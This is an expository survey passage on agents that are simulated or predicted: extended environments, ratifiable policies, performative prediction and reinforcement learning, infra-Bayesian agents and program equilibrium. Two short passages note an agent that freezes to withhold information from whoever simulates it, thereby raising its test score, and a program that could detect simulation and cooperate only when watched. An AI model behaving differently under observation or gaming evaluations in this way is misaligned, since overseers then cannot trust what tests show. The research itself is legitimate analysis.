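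Alexander argues in *Extended subdomains* that running copies of the agent solves a general problem in testing social intelligence. An intelligent opponent needs far more code than a simple game, so a collection of simple tests can't contain one. A test that can run the agent can use a copy as the opponent instead of including code for one. His example is a game of rock-paper-scissors against a copy that trains twice on every move, which takes about 20 lines of code. He says that playing against a copy can still be social, because copies with different training behave differently. For example, one could first train a chess opponent on 50 years of random input. However, a weak agent gets a weak opponent, so two agents' scores may not be comparable. The same problem arises when the language model being tested also plays the customer.

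### When a copy stops standing for the original

In Crying Baby, the copy is supposed to be a different character. In Ignore Rewards, the copy has to do exactly what the real agent would have done, which identical code doesn't guarantee.

Randomness is the most common obstacle to building these environments. Suppose an agent ignores its rewards and tosses a coin to choose between left and right, and the environment gives it +1 when its copy makes the same choice and −1 otherwise. If the copy tosses its own coin, the two match half the time and the agent averages zero. If both read from a shared list of coin tosses, they always match and the agent gets +1 every turn, although it still ignores its rewards.

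Alexander and colleagues call an agent class semi-deterministic if any two of its agents with the same training act identically within one run of the program, though their behavior may change from one run to the next. Agents can still behave randomly if all the copies read from one list of random numbers that the program generates at the start and never changes. Standard learning algorithms aren't semi-deterministic by default, so Alexander and colleagues modified them before testing, and the scores are for the modified versions.

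If an agent stores notes in a file and its copy writes to the same file, running the copy changes what the real agent reads next. The environment then alters the agent by observing it, which separate copies were meant to prevent.

*Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2022) describes a subtler case, in which the environment uses no copy but runs the agent's own policy a second time on a different observation. The paper proposes training video game characters to ignore a player they can see. After a guard acts, the training program erases the player from the guard's view, computes what the guard would have done, and penalizes the guard if the two actions differ. The guard may still chase a player who is about to steal the treasure if losing the treasure would reduce its reward by more than the penalty.

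Suppose the guard's policy uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces random-looking numbers by updating an internal state. Choosing the real action moves the generator forward, so the second call uses a different number, and the two actions can differ even if the guard ignores the player. The extra call also changes the numbers the guard gets later, so the check can affect the guard's training even when the penalty is zero. Alexander and Pedersen suggest giving each policy its own generator and updating it only when the policy trains, so that hypothetical calls don't change it.

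### Histories that the agent would never reach

An extended environment can also put the copy in a situation that the agent could never get into. Alexander and colleagues call a history possible for an agent if every action in it is the one that the agent would have taken at that point, and impossible otherwise. Rewards and observations don't make a history impossible, however strange they are.

Two agents may agree on every possible history and disagree on impossible ones. No ordinary environment can tell them apart, because it only ever responds to what they do. Alexander and colleagues prove that an extended environment can, using two actions *a* and *b* and a single observation:

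- The first agent always takes *a*.
- The second agent also takes *a*, with one exception. If its history shows that it began with *b*, received no reward and saw the usual observation again, it takes *b*.
- Before the first turn, the environment computes what the agent would do after exactly that history. It gives an initial reward of 1 if the answer is *a* and 0 if the answer is *b*. All later rewards are 0.

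Neither agent ever begins with *b*, so the exception never applies and both always take *a*. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0, even though a tester could not tell them apart by watching them in ordinary environments, however long the test ran.

In Tempting Button, the imagined histories are always possible, since the environment changes only the latest observation and the agent took all the earlier actions. Ignore Rewards often produces impossible histories. In the left-right example, the agent went left twice. With all rewards set to 0, it would have gone left and then right, so from turn 3 on the copy is given a history that the agent would never have produced.

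### A proposed measure of self-reflection

Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent needs to consider its own hypothetical behaviour to do well across many extended environments, because otherwise many of the rewards will look random. They compare this to a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box, where the box stands for the agent itself. Looking inside carries no penalty, so a player who looks has an advantage over one who doesn't.

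They turn this idea into a measure by adapting the "universal intelligence" of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which is a weighted average of an agent's performance over all ordinary environments that a computer can run. The new measure uses extended environments instead:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

Here *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π gets in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The sum includes only environments in which every computable agent's total reward lies between −1 and 1.

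Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest program in every case. The number also depends on the programming language. Alexander and colleagues show that the two agents from the proof get different scores in some languages, because one can design a language that gives nearly all the weight to the environment that separates them.

For practical use, Alexander and colleagues averaged over the 25 environments in their library with equal weights. They also ran each agent on an "opposite" of every environment, with the rewards multiplied by −1. An agent that ignores the environment scores zero, because its rewards in each environment and its opposite cancel out.

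### Freezing in impossible histories

Alexander and colleagues then looked for a way to raise an agent's score. Their "reality check" turns any agent π into a new agent that first checks whether its history is possible. If it is, the new agent acts as π would. If not, it forever repeats the action π would have taken first. They compare the new agent to someone who suspects they are dreaming and wonders, "How did I get here?"

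In real play, the history always consists of the agent's own actions, so the check always passes. The new agent therefore behaves exactly like the old one in every ordinary environment. In an extended environment, it changes only what the copy does in impossible histories, which can change the rewards and so the agent's later behaviour. In the left-right example, the effect is large:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
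|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real action | left | left | right | left | left | left |
| Action if all rewards had been 0 | left | right | left | left | left | left |
| Reward | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

From turn 3 onward, the copy stays fixed on "left", so the environment now rewards going left. Even this very simple agent soon learns this, and its long-run average reward rises from 0 to 1.

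Alexander and colleagues tested the reality check in a harder setting, using CartPole, a standard exercise in which a learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The first experiment combined CartPole with Ignore Rewards by adding a second choice, like choosing between two joysticks that differ only in colour and control the cart in the same way. The learner loses reward whenever it uses a different joystick from the one it would have used if all rewards had been 0. The second experiment combined CartPole with the environment that rewards acting like a slower learner. In each experiment, they ran DQN and PPO with and without the reality check for 10,000 episodes, using 10 random seeds. The check significantly improved both algorithms in both experiments.

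It also helped all four standard learners on the library as a whole, where Alexander and colleagues ran each agent for 100,000 steps per environment:

| Agent | Score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

### Does a high score show self-reflection?

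The agent called Simple has the highest score in the table. It does no self-examination and takes the first action on its list that has never led to a punishment after the current observation. Alexander and colleagues attribute this result to the library, which they call unsophisticated. They also warn against using the table to rank the learning algorithms, because they tested each one only with its default settings. PPO, for example, did best of the four learners in Tempting Button but by far the worst on the library.

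The gains from the reality check are also weak evidence of self-reflection. Alexander and colleagues argue that the check is inherently self-reflective because the agent looks back over a history and checks whether it would really have acted that way. That describes the check fairly, but the real agent always passes it, so the check never changes what the real agent does. The score rises because the copy becomes predictable, as it did for the left-right agent, whose only information about itself is its last action.

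The check also doesn't help in every environment that depends on hypothetical behaviour. It makes no difference in Tempting Button, where the imagined histories are all possible. The same is true of the variant of Ignore Rewards in which the copy picks its own actions. The two CartPole experiments used environments in which Alexander and colleagues expected the check to work, so they are stronger evidence for the explanation of why freezing helps than for a general gain in self-reflection.

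Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that freezing would lower the score in some possible environments, but they consider these contrived. Some seem quite natural, though. A tester might want to know how driving software would recover after overtaking on a blind bend, which the software would never do. With the reality check, the simulated car would repeat the first action it ever took, and the tester would learn nothing about its recovery. The 2021 version of the paper describes the agent as freezing to avoid giving information to whoever is simulating it. This violates Kovarik and colleagues' condition that the agent must be unable to tell a simulation from reality, and the agent's score can go up as a result.

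A more basic difficulty is that the measure, by definition, counts only environments that respond in the same way to any two programs that compute the same policy. An agent that examines itself before acting therefore gets the same score as a lookup table that lists the same actions, so self-reflection can raise the score only by changing what the agent does.

Alexander and Pedersen give an example in which the environment can do the agent's self-examination for it. They describe a wrapper that shows a guard what it would do if the player were erased from view. The wrapper calls itself, but halts because the second view contains no player to erase. They prove that the guard's actions and rewards are the same if the environment supplies this information instead. They think the information should help the guard learn when to ignore the player, though they report no experiments. It would be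 less useful in Tempting Button. A learner told that it would push a button could predict its losses in the empty rooms, but it would still earn a point by pushing whenever it saw a button.

A learner can do well in Tempting Button without introspection, although Alexander and colleagues write that an agent there seems to have no other way of discovering the rule. Suppose the learner pushes every button for 1,000 turns, pushes none for the next 1,000, and then keeps whichever policy earned more. It averages about −0.5 in the first period and +0.5 in the second, so it stops pushing for good. In the opposite environment, where the rewards are reversed, it ends up pushing every button, which is the best policy there. It never has to consider what it would do in another situation, because it compares the results of whole policies instead of single actions.

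## What does a learner settle on when rewards depend on its policy?

The learner at the end of the last section did well in Tempting Button because it compared whole policies. Most learning algorithms instead compare actions, estimating what each one earns and taking the better ones more often. If the rewards also depend on the policy, this can lead a learner away from the best policy, and sometimes the learner never settles on one.

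### Newcomb's problem with a learner

In the Newcomb-like decision processes that Bell and colleagues study, both the reward and the next state can depend directly on the agent's policy. The main difference from a game is that the environment may respond to the policy in any way, while the other players in a game choose their best replies. Human drivers near a self-driving car, for example, probably don't reason well about rare crashes.

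Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state and small payoffs. Let *p* be the agent's probability of one-boxing, which is also the probability that the opaque box is full.

| | Box full (probability *p*) | Box empty (probability 1 − *p*) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 | 10*p* |
| Two-box | 15 | 5 | 5 + 10*p* |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing whatever *p* is. But the average reward of the whole policy is

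*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

Suppose a learner starts at *p* = 0.5. One-boxing earns it 5 on average and two-boxing earns 10, so it two-boxes more often. When *p* reaches 0.1, the averages are 1 and 6. Two-boxing still earns 5 more, so the learner keeps shifting toward it until it always two-boxes. Its average reward falls from 7.5 to 5, even if its estimates for both actions are accurate throughout.

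In Alexander and colleagues' version, learners soon began one-boxing because the copy's prediction always matched their choice. Here the prediction and the action are separate draws from the same policy, so a single act of one-boxing does not affect whether the box is filled.

### The term that a policy gradient leaves out

Some algorithms adjust the policy directly. They estimate how the average reward would change if an action became slightly more likely, and take a small step in the direction that increases it. This estimated slope is called a policy gradient. If one-boxing earns *r*₁(*p*) on average and two-boxing earns *r*₂(*p*), the policy earns *p* *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₂, and the slope is

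(*r*₁ − *r*₂) + (*p* *r*₁′ + (1 − *p*) *r*₂′),

where *r*₁′ and *r*₂′ are the rates at which the two averages change with *p*. The difference *r*₁ − *r*₂ is −5. Both averages rise by 10 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so the other bracket is 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10. The true slope is therefore +5.

An ordinary policy gradient includes only the −5, so it has the right size but the wrong sign. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the environment's terms drop out of the standard formula because the environment doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. This normally lets the learner improve without a model of the world, but in Newcomb's problem the omitted term matters most.

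The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin who draws from the same policy. If both cooperate with probability *p*, defecting earns 1 + *p* more than cooperating, but the policy's average is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is highest when both always cooperate. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that a language model, Kimi K2.6, moved toward causal decision theory after reinforcement learning in environments like this one. It was tested on 130 questions that separate causal decision theory from evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. After training, 24 answers had moved from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and 2 had moved the other way. One would expect this shift from the algebra, but the result covers only one model and one benchmark.

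### Why a learner that settles must settle on a ratifiable policy

A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that this policy is followed. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is ratifiable, because the box is then empty, so two-boxing earns 5 and one-boxing earns nothing. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because the box is then full, so two-boxing would earn 15 instead of 10. The term comes from philosophy, where some decision theorists hold that a rational decision must pass a test of this kind. Others disagree because a ratifiable policy can earn less than one that isn't, as in this example, where always two-boxing earns half as much as always one-boxing.

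Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner keeps a value estimate for each action and its policy converges, the final policy is ratifiable. They assume that the estimates become accurate for the final policy and that in the long run the learner takes only the actions it rates highest. Suppose the final policy included an action that earned 0.2 less than the best one. Once every estimate was within 0.05 of the true value, the learner would rate that action below the best one and take it less and less, so the final policy could not include it.

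A learner must keep trying every action to estimate their rewards accurately. If it stops exploring, it can end at a policy that is only weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it still takes earn the same. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as one-boxing, trivially meets this condition. So a learner that starts out convinced that two-boxing is worthless, and never tries it, can one-box forever and earn 10. It does better than one that keeps exploring, but only because it happened to start with that belief.

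Even weak ratifiability can rule out the best policy. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, both actions receive a penalty of 100(*p* − ½)², where *p* is the probability of the first action, and the first action also receives a bonus of 1. The best policy takes the first action 50.5 per cent of the time. But under that policy the first action's reward is always 1 higher than the second's, so a learner takes the first action more often and the penalty grows.

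A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent and an opponent with the same policy each choose *a* or *b*. The agent gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing *a* is ratifiable, as is always choosing *b*. Choosing *a* one third of the time is also ratifiable, since both actions then earn an average of 2/3. A learner that starts just above one third earns more from *a* and drifts towards an average reward of 2, while one that starts just below drifts towards an average of 1.

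### Why there is always somewhere to settle

If the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists. The case with one state and two actions shows why. Let *g*(*p*) be how much more the first action earns than the second when the agent takes the first with probability *p*. Always taking the first action is ratifiable if *g*(1) is zero or more, and always taking the second is ratifiable if *g*(0) is zero or less. Otherwise *g*(0) is positive and *g*(1) is negative, so because *g* is continuous, it equals zero for some *p* in between. Both actions are equally good at that *p*, so taking the first action with that probability is ratifiable.

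For more actions and states, Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Take any policy, hold the environment's response to it fixed, and collect all the policies that are best against that response. A ratifiable policy is one that belongs to its own collection. Kakutani's theorem says that such a policy exists if every collection is non-empty and includes all mixtures of its members, and if a limit of best policies is still a best policy. Continuity supplies the last condition. (A later section applies the same theorem to programs that predict one another.)

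In Death in Damascus, a puzzle that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, the ratifiable policy is a mixture. Death will come for the agent tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo, and has already chosen the city where it predicts the agent will be. In Bell and colleagues' version, the agent gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting it. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability *p*, Death goes there with probability *p* too, so staying in Damascus earns 10(1 − *p*) on average and going to Aleppo earns 10*p*. These are equal only when *p* is one half. The policy as a whole earns 20*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which also reaches its maximum, 5, when *p* is one half. The ratifiable policy therefore earns the most here, unlike in Newcomb's problem.

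In the asymmetric version, meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability *q*, going there pays 5*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 5*q* on average, and going to Damascus pays 10*q*. The two are equal at *q* = 2/3, where each pays about 6.67. This is again both the only ratifiable policy and the best one.

A ratifiable policy may not exist if the rewards change discontinuously with the policy. For example, Death might read the exact probability *p* that the learner goes to Damascus, and go there if *p* is at least one half and to the other city otherwise. The city without Death would then always be the better choice, so no policy would be ratifiable.

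### Learners that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. The ε-greedy learner, a common design, takes the action it currently rates highest, except for a small and shrinking probability ε of trying another. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose between the two cities with equal probability. An ε-greedy learner never mixes evenly, so it can't converge to that policy, and if it keeps exploring, it can't converge to any other. It stays in one city until its estimate for that city drops, then moves to the other. Even if it spends half its days in each, it earns almost nothing, because Death responds to the policy the learner has that day.

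A softmax learner can mix actions, taking each with a probability that rises with its estimated value. At a high setting of a parameter called the temperature, the learner chooses almost at random, and as the temperature falls it increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners in the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, with a temperature of *n*^(−α) on turn *n*, so a larger α means faster cooling. They ran 20,000 learners for every α in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 for every α in steps of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where the graph had an unexpected kink. They counted a learner as converged if its estimated value for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 turns.

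With slow enough cooling, the learners reliably converged to the two-thirds mixture. A learner that cools too fast can get stuck in Aleppo, earning 5, because it stops visiting Damascus before it learns that Death is no longer there. The kink at 0.5 was still there after the extra runs, so it doesn't seem to be noise.

Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, in which a softmax learner that keeps exploring almost surely never converges. There are three actions in a cycle, with probabilities *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Each action's average reward is the probability of the next action in the cycle, plus a bonus that applies only while all three probabilities are above one quarter:

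8,788 × (the action's own probability) × (*x*₁ − ¼)(*x*₂ − ¼)(*x*₃ − ¼).

Only the even mixture is ratifiable. But if the learner is slightly away from it, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the actions earn about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92 respectively. The most likely action also earns the most, so the learner takes it even more often and moves further from the even mixture. Far from that mixture, the bonus disappears and the learner follows the rewards around the cycle.

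The Repellor Problem is artificial, but a simple variant of rock-paper-scissors seems to behave similarly. The opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner, who gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. A learner that mostly plays rock faces an opponent that does the same, so the learner switches to paper, then to scissors, and so on. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that slowly cooling softmax learners never converge in this game. Five simulated runs fit the conjecture. In five more runs with an ε-greedy learner, even the fraction of past games in which the learner had played rock kept swinging, with each swing longer than the one before.

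These learners may be better off not converging, because the only ratifiable policy, mixing evenly, is also the worst policy. It earns −3 a game, since it makes draws as rare as possible and the average decisive game earns −4.5. Always playing rock would make every game a draw and earn 0, which is the best any policy can do.

Bell and colleagues also prove that if an ε-greedy learner's policy keeps changing but the frequencies of its actions settle, every action that keeps a positive share of the turns must earn the same reward when the learner takes only that action. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns 0, so such a learner can't settle into visiting Aleppo two thirds of the time.

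### Predictions that change what they predict

Research in statistics separately reached much the same distinction. A bank's credit model changes how people apply for loans, and a school's forecast of who will drop out changes who gets help. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues named this performative prediction. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about, and performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it brings about. A stable model is a fixed point of retraining, because retraining on the new data produces the same model.

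In the bridge example from the first section, raising the forecast by 100 cars lowers traffic by 60, so if the city uses each day's count as the next day's forecast, the error shrinks by 40 per cent a day. A forecast that starts 3,000 cars too high is off by about 18 after ten days. If the drivers reacted twice as strongly, one forecast would still come true, but the daily forecasts would swing further and further away from it. Early convergence results in this field required weak reactions, as in the original example, and a well-behaved measure of error.

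Some problems have no stable model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Their remedy is to pick at random from all the models the learner has used so far. If the learner has low regret, meaning that its average error is close to that of the best single model on the same data, this mixture is approximately stable, however people react to the predictions. The proof is short because low regret and stability differ only by sampling error that averages out. In the example, a learner that retrains on all past outcomes makes predictions that approach one half, and the mixture becomes both stable and optimal. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal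 Model Deployments* (2026) adds that the mixture can be turned into a single stable model under the conditions of the early results.

When rewards depend on the policy, low regret is only weak evidence that the policy is good. A learner that always two-boxes in Newcomb's problem has zero regret, because it earns 5 each time and one-boxing would have earned 0 from the same empty box. Regret is calculated with the box's contents held fixed, even though a one-boxing policy would have led to a full box.

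### Stable policies and best policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these ideas to agents that act over many steps. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about. With a single state, stability is the same as ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is therefore the stable policy, although one-boxing is optimal once the policy's effect on the environment is counted.

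The gap can also appear in more ordinary settings. In one of Mandal and colleagues' examples, an agent takes action *a* with probability θ and otherwise takes *b*. With one choice of their constant, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for *a* and 0.5 + 0.2θ for *b*. Always taking *b* is stable and yields 0.5. Taking *a* a quarter of the time yields an average of 0.525, because sometimes taking *a* raises the reward for *b*.

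Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment reacts smoothly and the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, the theorem requires a penalty weight of about two million, which would far outweigh the rewards. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to several agents that learn separately. They proved approximate convergence in a class of games where the players' incentives are aligned in a certain sense.

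Random mixtures remove the need for such conditions in prediction, but Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that they do so only in part in reinforcement learning. A mixture is locally stable if changing its actions wouldn't help on average, with each state weighted by how often the mixture's policies visit it. It is globally stable if no other policy would do better in the environments that the mixture brings about. Mandal gives an algorithm that approaches local stability in any environment, even one that reacts in sudden jumps. But in one of his examples, an exactly locally stable mixture exists, while every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. The two can differ because local stability gives little weight to states that the policies rarely reach, even if another choice there would earn more reward.

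Two papers from 2025 aim for the optimal policy instead. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the full gradient, with one extra term for how the policy changes the rewards and another for how it changes the transitions. In Newcomb's problem, the reward term is the missing +10. To use these terms, the learner needs a model of how the environment responds to its policy. In a small grid world, the method reached an average return of about 18 over 20 random seeds, while an earlier method that seeks stability stayed near 0. The grid world was the only benchmark available for this kind of learning, so it is hard to tell how well the result generalizes.

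The algorithm in Chen and Huang (2025), *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, uses no such model. It changes the whole policy slightly in random directions, lets the environment respond, and compares the returns. In Newcomb's problem, a learner could try *p* = 0.45 and *p* = 0.55, get average returns of 7.25 and 7.75, and correctly estimate the slope as +5. The method provably gets close to the best policy if the environment reacts smoothly and the learner gets a large enough bonus for randomising. However, halving the permitted error takes at least 16 times as many policy evaluations, and in each one the environment must have time to respond to the new policy.

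### Agents that plan for the worst case

An agent that knows how its environment responds to policies could calculate the best one without trial and error, but it may not know this. A Bayesian agent gives a probability to each environment on a list and updates these probabilities as it learns, but its guarantees usually assume that the list includes the true environment. This assumption is doubtful if the environment contains other agents as complicated as the agent itself. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory meant for such cases. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first small working version.

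The agent may use ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. Where it has none, it keeps a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It picks the policy whose worst result across that set is best. Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks new values on every turn. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would not switch even if the first machine paid better for a while, because an adversary could be raising those payouts to lure it into switching.

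Updating takes more care than in the Bayesian case. Suppose there are two possibilities, A and B, and a light comes on with probability one half under both. If the light stays off, the agent gets a reward of 8 under A and 0 under B. If it comes on, the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 2 and a gamble that gives 0 under A and 6 under B.

| Plan if the light comes on | Average under A | Average under B | Worst case |
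|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Take the sure 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Before seeing the light, the agent prefers to gamble. Once the light is on, an agent that forgot about the other branch would compare the gamble's worst case of 0 with a guaranteed 2 and abandon its plan. To avoid this, the infra-Bayesian agent stores two things for each possibility: a weighted probability distribution over what may still happen, and a fixed offset for what can no longer happen. Here A has an offset of 4 and B has an offset of 0, so the agent still gambles. If the set contains only one possibility, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating, and in Aryal and colleagues' tests of this case, infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents behaved identically.

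In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p* and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)*p* + 1 − α. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 therefore changes the average payoff by 20α − 11, which is positive when α is above 0.55. The agent one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it, as it should. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it scored whole policies rather than single actions. Any agent that calculated the average payoff of each policy would have done the same without worst-case reasoning.

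The worst-case reasoning did matter in another experiment. The agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but it doesn't know which arm is which. In a risky world, the arm with the higher probability occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that was either right or badly wrong. Regret is the expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows everything.

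| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the right prior in risky worlds and avoided the catastrophe that hit the one with the wrong prior. In safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm, which yields 0.4 less reward per pull on average. Aryal and colleagues didn't test a Bayesian agent with a prior between these extremes. Since a catastrophe reduces reward by 1,000 and the better arm gains only 0.4 a pull, even a moderate prior probability of traps might have been enough to keep such an agent away from them.

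The working version handles only problems with a single state and a short list of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of turns. It has not yet had to learn from rewards alone that a predictor is responding to its policy.

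## How can two programs that simulate each other be made to stop?

The learners in the last section could find out about a predictor only through their rewards. In a program game, like the one with `mirror` in the first section, each program has the other's source code, so it can read or run its opponent directly. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player would gain by replacing only their own program.

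Several people came up with this setting separately. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, Howard in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and Rubinstein in his 1998 book. Tennenholtz named it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He was thinking of software that acts for people on the internet, such as eBay's automatic bidders, and he built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

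The setting is rare among people, who can't run each other's brains. In Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system it uses to allocate donations. He doesn't expect the owners of stock-trading programs to publish their code, because they gain nothing from letting competitors read it.

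### Cooperating only with an exact copy

All of these early papers contain some version of the text-comparing program from the first section:

```
def exact_copy(opponent):
    if source(opponent) == source(exact_copy):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

If both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, unlike in the ordinary one-shot game.

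Tennenholtz used the same trick to prove a much more general result, called a folk theorem after similar theorems about repeated games. If the players of a game could get certain payoffs by acting independently, with or without randomising, then some program equilibrium produces those payoffs if and only if each player gets at least as much as they could still get when everyone else tries to minimise their payoff. To reach such an equilibrium, all players submit the same program, which lists an agreed action and the harshest punishment for each player. The program carries out the agreement if all the texts match, and otherwise punishes whoever submitted something different.

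In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting, so the theorem allows very unequal outcomes. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only a third of the time. The first averages exactly 1 and the second about 4.33, and neither can do better by switching programs. Oesterheld told Filan that game theorists often regard folk theorems as good news, but that he has mixed feelings because so many bad outcomes can also be equilibria.

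The equilibrium is also fragile. A single extra space in one program makes both programs defect, and each player's payoff falls from 3 to 1. The same happens if one player writes "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who talk beforehand could agree on a text, but Oesterheld points out that this is difficult when people write complicated programs independently and at different times.

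Nakayama extended Howard's program to recognise similar programs too, and used a recursion theorem to prove that such a program exists for a computable notion of similarity. Somebody still has to choose that notion, and the most natural one, that two programs are similar if they always behave the same way, isn't computable.

### Running the opponent

A player cares about what the opponent does, not how its code is formatted, so one repair is to run the opponent's program and copy its action, as `mirror` does in the first section. This would work if the players moved in turn, because a player who sees that the other has already submitted `mirror` does best by submitting a program that cooperates. But if both players submit `mirror`, neither program ever answers, because each keeps simulating the other.

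Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small chance of answering at once. The resulting program is called the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability such as 0.01:

```
def grounded_fairbot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(grounded_fairbot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each run draws a random number between 0 and 1. A short chain might look like this:

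```
grounded_fairbot(grounded_fairbot)       draws 0.620, simulates
  grounded_fairbot(grounded_fairbot)     draws 0.171, simulates
    grounded_fairbot(grounded_fairbot)   draws 0.004, cooperates
```

The third run cooperates, the second copies it, and the first copies the second.

### Why the chain ends in cooperation

Each run ends the chain with probability ε, whatever happened before it. The chain is therefore longer than *n* runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the chain halts with probability 1. The run that ends it cooperates and every earlier run copies that answer, so both players always cooperate.

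There is always a first run, a second with probability 1 − ε, a third with probability (1 − ε)², and so on. The average number of runs is the sum

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

If ε is 0.01, a chain averages 100 runs, and half of all chains finish within 69. About one chain in 23,000 is longer than 1,000 runs, which is roughly Python's default recursion limit. Each player's program starts its own chain, so the whole game takes 200 runs on average.

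The extra line also leaves only one consistent outcome. When `mirror` meets itself, any probability of cooperation is consistent, as long as both programs have the same one. Now let two ε-grounded programs defect with probabilities *d*₁ and *d*₂. Each defects only if it simulates the other and sees a defection, so *d*₁ = (1 − ε)*d*₂ and *d*₂ = (1 − ε)*d*₁. Substituting gives *d*₁ = (1 − ε)²*d*₁, whose only solution is zero, so both programs always cooperate. The outcome depends on what the extra line returns, and if it returned "defect" instead, both programs would always defect.

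A decreasing counter, as described in the second section, would also end the regress. However, a program that receives a counter can tell how deep in the simulation it is. It could cooperate whenever the counter shows that it is being simulated, and defect when the counter is full and its answer counts. The ε-grounded program gives its opponent the same input that the opponent gets in the real game, so the input contains no such clue. (The designer still has to hide other clues, such as the clock and the list of unfinished calls.)

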